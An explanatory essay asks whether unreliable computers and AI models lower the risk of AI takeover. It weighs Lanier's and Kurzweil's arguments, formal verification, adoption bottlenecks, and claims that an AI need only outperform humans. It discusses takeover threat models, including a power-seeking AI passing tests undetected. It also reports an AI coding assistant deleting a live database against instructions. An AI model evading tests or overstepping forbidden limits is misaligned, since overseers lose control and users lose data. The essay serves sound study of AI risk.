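# Does Unreliable Software and Hardware Reduce the Risk from Advanced AI?

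## What reliability means and how it entered the argument about AI

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do, over repeated attempts and under changing conditions. It is an engineering term that has entered the debate over whether advanced AI could endanger humanity. Computers crash, chips wear out and AI models give wrong answers. Some people conclude that machines will never work well enough to overpower anyone. Others think these failures offer no protection, or are dangerous in themselves.

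The debate starts from the everyday observation that computer systems often fail. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email and Teams services went down around the world, and a malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, caused the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. Problems followed at United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Marriott. Even the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified communications, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. *Is everything just broken?* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, reported that stranded travellers wondered whether a cyberattack was to blame, and that the novelist Stephen King suggested online that aliens had landed.

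The official explanations were a software defect, a new router and a botched update. Nobody has produced evidence that the outages had a common cause, or that an AI system caused any of them. Microsoft ruled out AI agents, and the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). AI may have contributed indirectly, because AI tools now find software flaws much faster than before and organisations are rushing to patch them. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November security release covered 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier, and that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA outage on a patch.

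### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers have a careful vocabulary for this sort of trouble. In the standard version, from Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a fault is the cause of the trouble, such as a defect in a program or a burst of radiation. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is the event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. Many faults never get that far. They lie dormant until some combination of conditions sets them off, and even then the system may overwrite the error before anyone is affected. (In writing about AI, "error" mostly keeps its ordinary meaning of a mistake.)

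The Microsoft outage shows the whole chain from fault to failure. The defect entered the company's networking gateway servers in July and went unnoticed for about four months. In November, a routine shift of Teams traffic put more load on the gateway when about 14 per cent of server capacity was already missing for an unrelated reason. Servers stopped responding and their traffic moved to the servers that were still working, which then stopped responding too, until more than 80 per cent were unresponsive. According to IBTimes UK, the service took more than a day to recover fully.

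Failures also pass from one system to the next. Avizienis and colleagues point out that when a component stops delivering correct service, its failure becomes an external fault for whatever depends on it. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, stopped working in November because a system it depended on had failed, though the company found nothing wrong with the AI.

In the same vocabulary, reliability is "continuity of correct service". It differs from safety, which is the absence of catastrophic consequences. A lift that halts between floors whenever a sensor misreads is unreliable but fairly safe, while one that runs perfectly for ten years and then drops is reliable but unsafe.

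Capability, as distinct from reliability, refers to the hardest things a system can do at all, however often it fails at them. A program that proves a difficult theorem on one attempt in fifty is very capable but unreliable, whereas a pocket calculator can do very little but almost never gets a sum wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests of AI agents on this distinction. Agents are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or buying goods. One of the paper's measures scores an agent's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. But an agent that fails every time also scores 1, so consistency is only part of reliability.

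Brittleness is the tendency to break completely under a small error or change. In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Lanier (2000) wrote, "Software breaks before it bends." One mistyped character can stop a program that has a million correct ones, whereas a worn tyre gets worse gradually. AI agents are brittle in their own way. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails because a database returns its columns in a different order, or because a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Engineers go to great lengths to build systems that instead keep offering a slower or reduced service while part of the system is broken.

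One way they do so is redundancy, which means using several components, copies or checks so that one fault does not cause a failure. For example, two computers perform the same calculation and a third device compares the answers. Redundancy works often enough that people forget it is there, but it also introduces new faults. During that same week in November, the human-resources software company Workday was testing its disaster recovery site, the backup meant to take over in an emergency. The backup unexpectedly connected to the live databases, and Workday shut customers out while it checked the data, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*.

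### Three ways for a computer to fail

People say "the computer failed" when there is a bug in written code, a physical fault in the hardware, or a wrong output from a trained model whose code and chips both work properly. These failures have little in common, and it helps to separate them in the argument about AI.

A bug, such as the Microsoft defect, is an error in the instructions, which the machine follows exactly. In a hardware fault, the machine fails to follow correct instructions because a part was defective when made, has worn out, or has been struck by a cosmic ray.

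A trained model can go wrong without a hardware fault or a programming bug. Its behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusted to fit data, and only slightly from rules that a programmer wrote. The computer can do every multiplication correctly and the model can still give a false answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the usual failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite worse cases, including Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

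The root of this distinction is older than most computers. Turing (1950) contrasted "errors of functioning", which come from a mechanical or electrical fault, with "errors of conclusion", in which a machine in good working order produces a false statement. A machine might have some method of drawing general conclusions from examples, Turing wrote, and "we must expect such a method to lead occasionally to erroneous results." That is a fair description of a trained model, written decades before anyone had a useful one. (An ordinary bug fits neither of Turing's classes very neatly.)

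Evidence about one kind of failure may not apply to another, because the causes and remedies differ. Avizienis and colleagues explain that running identical copies of a computer protects well against physical faults, assuming that hardware components fail independently, as when a cosmic ray hits one machine but not the next. Identical copies don't protect against a bug that the same input reliably triggers, because every copy contains it. For that, engineers need versions that separate teams have designed differently. Returning to an earlier state and trying again often avoids bugs that depend on rare coincidences of timing and load. Trained models fall somewhere between these cases. Copies of one model share the same parameters and so tend to fail on the same inputs, but a model can also answer the same question differently on two attempts, in which case asking again may help.

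Chip failure rates help estimate how long a computation can run before it needs a restart, but not whether its conclusions are true. The number of bugs in an email system is weak evidence about the quality of an AI model's plan, and a chatbot's invented legal citation does not show that its data centre is about to fail. Some connections between these kinds of failure are real, but they have to be shown case by case. A model cannot run when its servers are down, as Copilot's users discovered, and when a model writes flawed code, its mistake becomes an ordinary bug in someone else's system.

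Real incidents don't always fit one category. While a contractor was installing a new router at an FAA radio site in Arkansas, ageing network equipment became unstable under roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This was a hardware problem in a sense, but the first accounts describe an overload, and investigators were still looking for the root cause a day later. Avizienis and colleagues distinguish 31 likely combinations of fault, including wrong settings that people introduce while reconfiguring a system, so a division into three kinds is a simplification. It is still enough to show that, on the published accounts, the November outages are evidence about software, maintenance and old equipment, and have little bearing on how well AI models reason.

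### Reliable compared with what

A success rate means little without something to compare it with. Absolute reliability is the success rate measured against a fixed standard, such as 99.9 per cent. Industries whose failures can kill people set very high standards. Rabanser and colleagues quote the FAA's target for aircraft, which is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

People choose and revise standards like these. Avizienis and colleagues describe AAS, a planned replacement for the US air traffic control system. Its original specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, or 99.99999 per cent uptime. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes a year, or about 99.999 per cent. They cite the project, which failed completely in development and wasted $1.5 billion, as an example of organisational incompetence.

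Relative reliability compares how often a machine succeeds at a job with how often those institutions, or the people in them, succeed at it. Suppose an AI system handles 97 insurance claims in 100 correctly and the claims department handles 94. The system falls well short of a 99.9 per cent standard but is more reliable than the department. If the department then has a second clerk check every file and reaches 98, it becomes more reliable than the system, though no individual clerk has improved. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the system is compared with one person working alone or with an organisation that checks its own work. An airline passenger wants to know the absolute figure, while a firm deciding whether to replace its staff will look closely at the relative one.

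Neither side can be perfect. Avizienis and colleagues write that because faults are unavoidable, systems "are never totally available, reliable, safe, or secure". Their definition of a system can include the people who operate it.

### Takeover, accident and the three positions

The harm can also be of two kinds, a takeover or an accident. A takeover is an AI system, or a group of them, gaining lasting control over humanity against its will. An accident is serious harm from an AI system that malfunctions without aiming at the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction, but it classes both as malfunctions, under the headings "reliability challenges" and "loss of control". Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report judged that, as of February 2026, AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss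 of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

Reliability always means reliability at something, and engineers measure it against the function that a system's makers intended. An AI system that set out to seize power would fail disastrously by that measure, but it might still carry out its own plan very consistently. A low score on a test of customer-service tasks therefore does not directly show how an AI would perform at a takeover. Rabanser and colleagues state that their tests cover natural variation and incidental faults and do not address an AI's values.

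In 1950 Turing had to answer the objection that machines *cannot* make mistakes, so an interrogator would unmask a computer posing as a person by its deadly accuracy at arithmetic. Half a century later Lanier complained instead that enthusiasts for superintelligent machines had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which crash. Yampolskiy (2021) started from much the same fact as Lanier but reasoned in the opposite direction. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, he took the "abysmal safety and security of modern software" as grounds for expecting future AI to be unsafe.

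Both also generalise from the software people know to machines that do not yet exist. Turing thought people generalised about machines from too small a sample. They had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each built for one narrow purpose, and naturally concluded that all machines must be like that.

Three positions have come out of this. The first is that unreliability protects us, because machines that break so easily could not carry out anything as long and difficult as a takeover. The second, a reply to the first, is that an AI only has to be better than the humans it is up against, not perfect. The third is that unreliability is itself the danger, because people are handing important work to systems that go wrong.

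## The case that unreliable computers make takeover unlikely

The fullest statement of the view that unreliability protects humanity is still Lanier's essay of November 2000. Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, was arguing with friends and colleagues he called "cybernetic totalists", to whom he ascribed six beliefs. Most are philosophical, such as the belief that people are only patterns of information, but the sixth is a prediction that computers will soon become "ultra-intelligent masters of physical matter and life", perhaps around 2020. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had just described a frightening version in the magazine Wired, in which machines would learn to reproduce and improve themselves and would one day displace humanity. Lanier asked readers to judge his reply to the prediction separately from his views on consciousness, which is easy to do because the reply is mostly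 about engineering.

### Lanier's argument

Lanier expected hardware to keep improving. The computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling about every 18 months, a trend called Moore's Law, and at that rate machines would be a million times faster in about 30 years. But he thought software had failed to keep pace and was in some ways getting worse. He called this a reverse Moore's Law, in which programs grow slower and more bloated until they use up the speed and memory that new hardware provides.

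Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. In about 1990 the job took an hour. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, he had to leave it running overnight. Part of the reason is that many methods take more than twice as long when the amount of data doubles. If the running time grows with the square of the data, ten times as much data means a hundred times as much work, and a computer ten times faster will still take ten times as long. Lanier also blamed mismatches between components, such as hard disks whose capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them.

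Lanier blamed the rest on brittleness. When one small mistake can stop a whole program, people are reluctant to change old code that works. They build around it, and other people's products come to depend on its quirks. Programmers call such inherited code "legacy" code and the dependence on it "lock-in". Lanier argued that as a program grows, more effort goes into reconciling pieces written in different contexts. Deadlines make this worse because planning ahead takes time, and shortcuts leave more work for the next programmer. Lanier suspected that such failings might appear "even if non-human agents were writing the code".

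Lanier then asked whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or because of the nature of software itself. If predictions of an AI takeover had any credibility, he wrote, this was "the single most important question related to the future of mankind". If human error is the cause, a machine that programs better than people can clean up its own code and then design a better successor. But if the difficulty is inherent in software, the machine will run into the same trouble as its makers, however clever it is.

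Lanier claimed only "metaphorical support" for the second answer, drawn from evolution, which has produced astonishing things but nearly always slowly. In living things and computers alike, he argued, slow-changing layers protect fast-changing ones, and a layer that changes fast cannot change very much. Germs quickly adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He did not expect a neural network running on Linux to grow large enough to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system, because the network was the fast layer. The comparison's main weakness is that evolution cannot plan. Lanier himself described it as "brilliant at optimizing, but stupid at strategizing", whereas a programmer who sees that two layers must change together can change both.

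Lanier drew two conclusions from this, and his essay moves between them. The first is that nobody will build the dangerous machine, because someone would have to write the software that starts its self-improvement, and humans had "given absolutely no evidence" of being able to. The second is that such a machine, if it did exist, would break down or need people to look after it. He joked that just as superintelligent robots are about to consume humanity, a Windows crash will save it, leaving the robots to beg for a reboot. He also forecast "a planet of helpdesks", in which maintaining computers would occupy almost everyone alive if hardware went on improving for another 20 or 30 years while software stayed mediocre. He called the maddening features of computers "the best insurance our species has", including against engineered plagues, because bad software would keep biological engineering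 difficult and expensive.

Whether anyone can build such a machine (capability) is a separate question from whether it would keep running (reliability), so evidence can overturn a conclusion about one without affecting the conclusion about the other.

### Kurzweil's replies

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, was one of the people Lanier was criticising. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) attributed Lanier's view to "engineer's pessimism", in which someone absorbed in today's difficulties underestimates how far the field will advance. In response to the charge that software is brittle, he pointed to programs on which lives depend, such as those that land aircraft or monitor patients in intensive care. He said he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software, whereas human pilots had caused crashes.

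This is a good answer to the claim that all complex software breaks, but Lanier's claim was a little narrower. He had written that nobody could get computers to perform complex tasks "in a reliable but modifiable way", and that people could only approximate this at great expense. Landing software does one well-defined job, and its makers can change it slowly and check every change, while a machine that keeps rewriting itself has neither advantage.

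Kurzweil was more persuasive on whether software was getting worse. He recalled that in 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program that had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes. He said that if programs still responded slowly, it was because users kept asking for more functions. He estimated that software development productivity doubled about every six years, while processor price-performance doubled about every year. The estimate was his own, but Lanier had already conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved.

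He also mentioned, as one approach among several, "self-organizing methods such as neural nets". These could make a system more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. In 2001 Kurzweil's main plan for human-level AI was to reverse engineer the brain, region by region. That plan has mattered much less than neural networks, which are the basis of the leading AI systems of 2026.

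The biologist Thomas Ray made a criticism much like Lanier's in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy* (2002). He saw "alarming failure rates" in the most complex things people build, including space probes, the Pentium chip and operating systems. The largest programs of the time had tens of millions of lines of code, and Ray thought it unlikely that anyone could manage hundreds of millions or billions. He expected computing power to reach human levels someday, but thought no amount of it would be intelligent without the right organisation.

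In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil answered this "criticism from failure rates" by asking which failure rates Thomas Ray meant. He argued that the Pentium's faults had been subtle and that Intel had quickly corrected them. Where failures were alarming, he said, human error was more often the cause. He added that an AI built on the brain's principles would not need billions of lines of code, and that "imperfection is an inherent feature of any complex process", including human intelligence. Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, a web page opposing pessimism about AI, reprints part of the chapter.

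Later evidence weakens Ray's worry about size. The Google engineers Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg reported in 2016 that the company kept about two billion lines of code in a single repository. The code makes up many programs rather than one, but Google's staff manage them together. Kurzweil's appeal to human error also has a weakness, because the people who operate a computer system cause some of its failures and repair most of them. An AI that pushed its operators aside would avoid their mistakes but also lose their repairs.

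### Crashing on the first run

One commenter in an online debate about AI risk argued that programmers rarely get anything complicated right the first time, and that most programs work only because someone has run them, watched them crash and fixed them many times over. The first AI designed to improve its own code would therefore almost certainly crash soon after someone switched it on. The commenter also expected developers to build many feeble versions before they built a dangerous one.

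But a crash would not end the project, because the developers will fix the fault and start again. Another participant argued that if the code has that many bugs, the first version whose intelligence works is very unlikely to have well-designed goals too. Debugging might even make this worse, because it removes the faults that stop a program and can leave those that only give it the wrong goals. The argument about feeble versions is stronger, because a long series of weak systems would give people time to study what goes wrong, provided that weak systems go wrong in the same ways as strong ones.

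Another commenter objected to reasoning from everyday software. The commenter compared it to concluding that nobody could build a railway strong enough for a train because a childhood toy broke easily. Software varies widely in quality, with websites near the bottom and the central parts of operating systems near the top, and companies sell buggy products because careful work takes time and skilled staff. The commenter assumed that the builders of a powerful AI would use the best methods available, including mathematical proof.

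### Proving software correct

That method is called formal verification. Engineers write a program's specification in a logical language and construct a proof that the code satisfies it for every input. A proof-checking program then confirms each step. Testing, by contrast, can only sample a program's behaviour. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is too many to try.

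The best-known success is seL4, the central part of an operating system. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that about 8,700 lines of code follow their specification, which means, among other things, that the code never crashes. The project took around 20 person-years, and the proof was more than 20 times as long as the program. This result makes Lanier's "essentially impossible" look too strong, though he was right about the expense.

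A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, provided the engineers' assumptions hold. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that throws the data away and returns an empty list satisfies it. Klein and colleagues also had to assume that the compiler, some low-level code and the hardware worked correctly. Assumptions like these can fail. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs, all caused by broken assumptions, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code.

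The forum commenter's guess about AI developers turned out to be wrong, because they train their models. Nobody has proved that a large language model behaves as it should, since nobody yet knows how to express requirements such as "gives good advice" or "has acceptable goals" in logic. Engineers can verify that a computer multiplies a model's numbers correctly, and they can prove some narrow facts about small neural networks, for example that slight changes to an image will not change the label a network gives it. The railway comparison is a fair reply to someone who thinks all software must be flimsy, but no one has designed an AI model the way engineers design a railway bridge to carry a known load.

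### Unreliability as a brake on adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known current version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their version does not depend on machines crashing at the crucial moment. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. New methods have to become products, and organisations have to adopt the products and change how they work, which they expect to take decades. In the future they describe, AI is far more advanced than it is today, but people and organisations still control it, and controlling AI becomes a growing share of people's work.

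Unreliability slows the later steps, because an employer who cannot predict when an agent will fail has to keep a person in charge of it. In *New Paper* (February 2026), which discusses the agent tests mentioned earlier, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that reliability lags behind capability and will remain a barrier to deployment unless developers work on it separately. They want accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent for high-stakes autonomous work, and they do not think agents built on language models are on track to reach it. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so if going from 90 to 99 per cent took two years, going on to 99.999 per cent would take another six. They call their findings tentative and admit that extending the recent trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in three years, though they think a straight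 line is the wrong model.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Testing is one such limit, because a system that took commands too literally or lacked common sense would fail earlier tests, and nobody would then give it important work.

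In this argument, people see the machine's defects and stop it, whereas in Lanier's essay the defects themselves stop it. The protection therefore depends on people's judgement, and it fails if they deploy unreliable systems anyway. It also works better against clumsiness than against bad aims, because an AI that wanted power and was competent enough to do its early jobs well would pass the tests that a clumsy one fails.

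Critics have disputed the conclusion more than the observation about reliability. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the gap between capability and reliability but still holds that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. It also rejects the idea that control is enough without alignment, which means making sure the AI has the right goals.

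Narayanan and Kapoor accept an important limit on the argument. In May 2026 they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case about misuse rests instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. The same limit seems to apply to an AI acting on its own outside its assigned work, because it would not need a company to reorganise around it. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that bottlenecks delay AI's bad effects as well as its good ones, but "especially" the useful ones that depend on integrating it into the economy.

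Unreliability also slows adoption least in software development, which is a problem for this argument because much of AI research consists of writing software. Rabanser and colleagues grant that people can tolerate a less reliable tool when someone reviews its output, and a programmer can run code to see whether it works. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, said that AI capabilities in software engineering and AI research are advancing very rapidly. He added that the "normal technology" framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for instance from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it.

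### Lanier's question in 2026

Lanier expected bad software to prevent recursive self-improvement. He assumed that an intelligent machine would be a program and that somebody would have to write its first version. But modern AI models get most of their abilities from training, and nobody wrote instructions for translating Portuguese or finding a bug. Lanier dismissed the hope that computers would "somehow become smart on their own". Something close to that happened, although the machines had an enormous amount of human writing to learn from. He concluded that nobody could build a highly capable machine, but the main premise of that argument no longer holds.

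Trained models are also free of the particular brittleness he had in mind. He complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics", but a trained model is itself statistical. Engineers routinely round off a model's numbers to save memory, and it still works almost as well, whereas random changes to the text of an ordinary program would ruin it. Models are brittle in other ways. Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well with server crashes but did much worse when someone reworded the instructions.

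Lock-in may also weaken. People leave old code in place largely because replacing it takes so much skilled labour, and AI agents can now do a growing share of that work. They should be well suited to translating programs from one programming language to another, since the old version shows what the new one has to do.

Agents' ability to write new software is harder to judge. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three co-authors, pointed out in their newsletter that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that students' operating systems are easy to find online. Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders could not check how much the agents had copied. The critics still saw the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long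 periods without getting stuck.

So far the evidence favours the first of Lanier's two answers. Much of the trouble he described came from the limits of human programmers, who often knew that old code needed replacing but did not have the years it would take. A machine that could replace it quickly would not face the problem in the same form. Some of the difficulty is inherent in software, since no programmer can make every algorithm scale well and a specification can always leave something out. AI models also write bugs, and they produce code faster than people can read it, so they may become a new source of legacy code.

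Lanier's other conclusion, that even a very clever machine would break down or need looking after, has held up better, since real computers still differ from ideal ones. Small errors can add up over a long plan, and an AI without human helpers would have to maintain its chips and power supplies as well as its code. Whether these problems would prevent a takeover depends on how often the AI would fail and how quickly it could recover, and Lanier estimates neither.

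Lanier (2014) later located the danger in the "actuator", the device that acts on the physical world. In *The Myth Of AI*, he imagined cheap assassination drones that anyone could make on a 3-D printer, and thought it would not matter whether terrorists or an AI sent them out. He still believed that no existing AI was good enough to run such drones. But with enough of them, "an utterly random process" could do the same damage, and in that case unreliable software would offer no protection.

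## The case that an AI need only outperform humans

The usual reply to Lanier, which Kurzweil made, is to compare computers with people instead of with an ideal machine. People forget appointments and make poor decisions when they are tired, yet they control much of what happens on Earth. An AI competing with them would only have to outperform them, which is much easier than never failing.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

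1. When two parties compete for control, it tends to go to the one that is more effective at achieving its aims.
2. Humans are themselves error-prone, both alone and in groups.
3. An AI could exceed humans in capability and reliability while still making mistakes.
4. Therefore an AI's mistakes do not rule out its gaining control over humanity.

All three premises are empirical, but the evidence for them is uneven. Hardly anyone disputes that humans make mistakes. The claim that an AI could outperform humans is partly a forecast, though tests of today's AI agents have some bearing on it. The claim about who ends up in control is a generalisation from history and biology, and critics attack it more than the other two.

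Humans err constantly and still came to dominate other species, so making errors evidently doesn't prevent dominance. AI's mistakes alone are therefore not enough reason to feel safe. This modest conclusion follows easily, but the argument doesn't show that a takeover is likely. In an online debate about AI risk, one participant held that a rogue agent's chances depend mostly on how capable it is relative to other agents, which is close to the first premise, but put the annual probability of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in a million.

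### What digital minds might do better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds in a passage of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI Impacts reprinted in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Five of them concern hardware. For example, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second.

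The list groups reliability with lifespan and sensors. Bostrom wrote that neurons are less reliable than transistors, so a brain has to use several neurons to encode a single bit of information. Brains also tire after a few hours of work and start to decay after a few decades, and he thought microprocessors had neither problem. Chips do wear out, but their owners can replace them. These comparisons are about components, so they give little support to the idea that an AI would reach fewer false conclusions than a person.

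Bostrom's software advantages are more relevant to mistakes of that kind. Software is easier to edit than a brain, so an experimenter can change one part and see what happens. It is also easy to copy, whereas each new human starts out helpless and remembers nothing that its parents learned. Copies could also share memories. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each would have whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. A developer who corrects an AI can replace every copy at once, whereas surgeons have to learn a better technique one by one. However, any unnoticed flaw will also be in every copy.

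Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, described similar advantages and added a list of human handicaps. For example, people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. When asked how much a company will have grown in five years, they may project its past growth. Sotala suggested that an AI might never have such biases. That now looks optimistic, because today's models learn from human writing and have picked up some of its biases. Sotala also warned that most of these advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. Developers can modify current models fairly easily but understand them poorly.

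More hardware doesn't always help much either. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction f of a job can be split among n processors, the job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. When f is 0.9, even a thousand processors make it less than ten times faster, because the remaining tenth of the work can't be split.

Sotala argued that a small advantage would nevertheless accumulate. A mind that thinks 10 per cent faster gains more than a month every year, and Sotala expected it to outcompete any rival with equal skills and resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that small advantages "can compound extremely quickly", and that an AI might need to be strongly superior on only one or two dimensions.

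A lead can accumulate without compounding. After ten years Sotala's faster mind has done eleven years' work, so it is still only 10 per cent ahead. A lead compounds when it makes further gains easier, as it does for a company that reinvests its profits. If two companies start out equal and one grows by 20 per cent a year while the other grows by 10, the first is about 2.4 times as large after ten years. Whether an AI's lead would compound depends on whether the AI could turn early gains into more computing power, money or skill, and on whether anyone stopped it.

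Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors as an example of modest advantages being enough to win. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Hernán Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men in the retreat, yet he returned and took the city the following year. So a side can make serious mistakes and still win. But Cortés also had a very large army of Indigenous allies, and smallpox had devastated the city, so Spanish technology and planning explain only part of the victory.

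### Why error-prone humans dominate other species

The comparison with other animals is probably the best-known support for the first premise. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks points out that humans are physically much weaker than tigers and gorillas, whose survival now depends on us. He also quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that less intelligent things do not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones.

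The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the example of chimpanzees to argue that the dominant party need not be better at everything. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, had written on his website, The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell's reply, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, which Russell calls "cold comfort" to a species that survives only because humans allow it.

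The memory example is doubtful. In a 2007 experiment a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, beat three university students at remembering digits that appeared briefly on a screen, but he had practised a version of the task and the students had not. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people who practised matched Ayumu's accuracy. In *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?* (Cook and Wilson, 2010), two students who practised did substantially better than he had. Ayumu may still be faster. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, he and another chimpanzee responded in about 0.7 seconds, while untrained adults took between 1 and 1.5 seconds. All these experiments had only a handful of subjects. Russell's argument doesn't depend on them, however, because chimpanzees are certainly better climbers than people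 and are still not in charge.

Individual brainpower is a poor explanation of human dominance. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that a single human without education or help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because his society has stored other people's discoveries and can coordinate millions of workers.

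Researchers who study cultural evolution give much the same explanation. The paper *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes fairly weak individual intelligence working across a whole population. Over many generations, people invent practices and keep the better ones, and the results can be far more sophisticated than anything a lone genius could devise. For example, people make bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, edible by leaching and toasting it at length. The amounts of cyanide that cause serious long-term harm are too small to taste, so a cook who relied on taste alone would stop too early. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* likens societies to brains, in that an innovation doesn't depend on a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron.

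Groups also make up for the failings of their members. Written records preserve what people forget, and a colleague can take over from someone who is exhausted. This redundancy lets unreliable individuals form a fairly reliable organisation. It supports the argument, since an AI built from faulty parts might do the same. But it also means that an AI slightly better than one person has not yet outperformed the human groups that dominate the planet. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. However, Grace suspects that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating.

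Other species give the premise less support. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't dominated them, according to AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, and Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. Intelligence doesn't seem to bring overwhelming power within human society either. By Grace's rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a useful advantage but far from domination. Carlsmith calls the species argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". His more important reservation is that people can influence how they build AI and what powers they give it, whereas chimpanzees couldn't influence how humans evolved.

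Dominance also does not guarantee long-term survival. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, accepts that humans are ecologically dominant, having grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand individuals 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion. But *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long. Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to the species that uses it. An AI might likewise gain control and later destroy itself through its own errors, but that would not help the people it had already displaced.

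### Institutions with AI of their own

If human power comes from organisations, an AI would have to outperform them. Bach made an early version of this objection in 2010, arguing that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On this view, AI will strengthen them without fundamentally changing the situation. Sotala replied that an organisation can hire more people but cannot make each of them think faster. As it grows, it becomes less efficient, and factions within it may divert it to their own ends. Copies of a single AI could avoid many of these problems, provided they actually share a goal.

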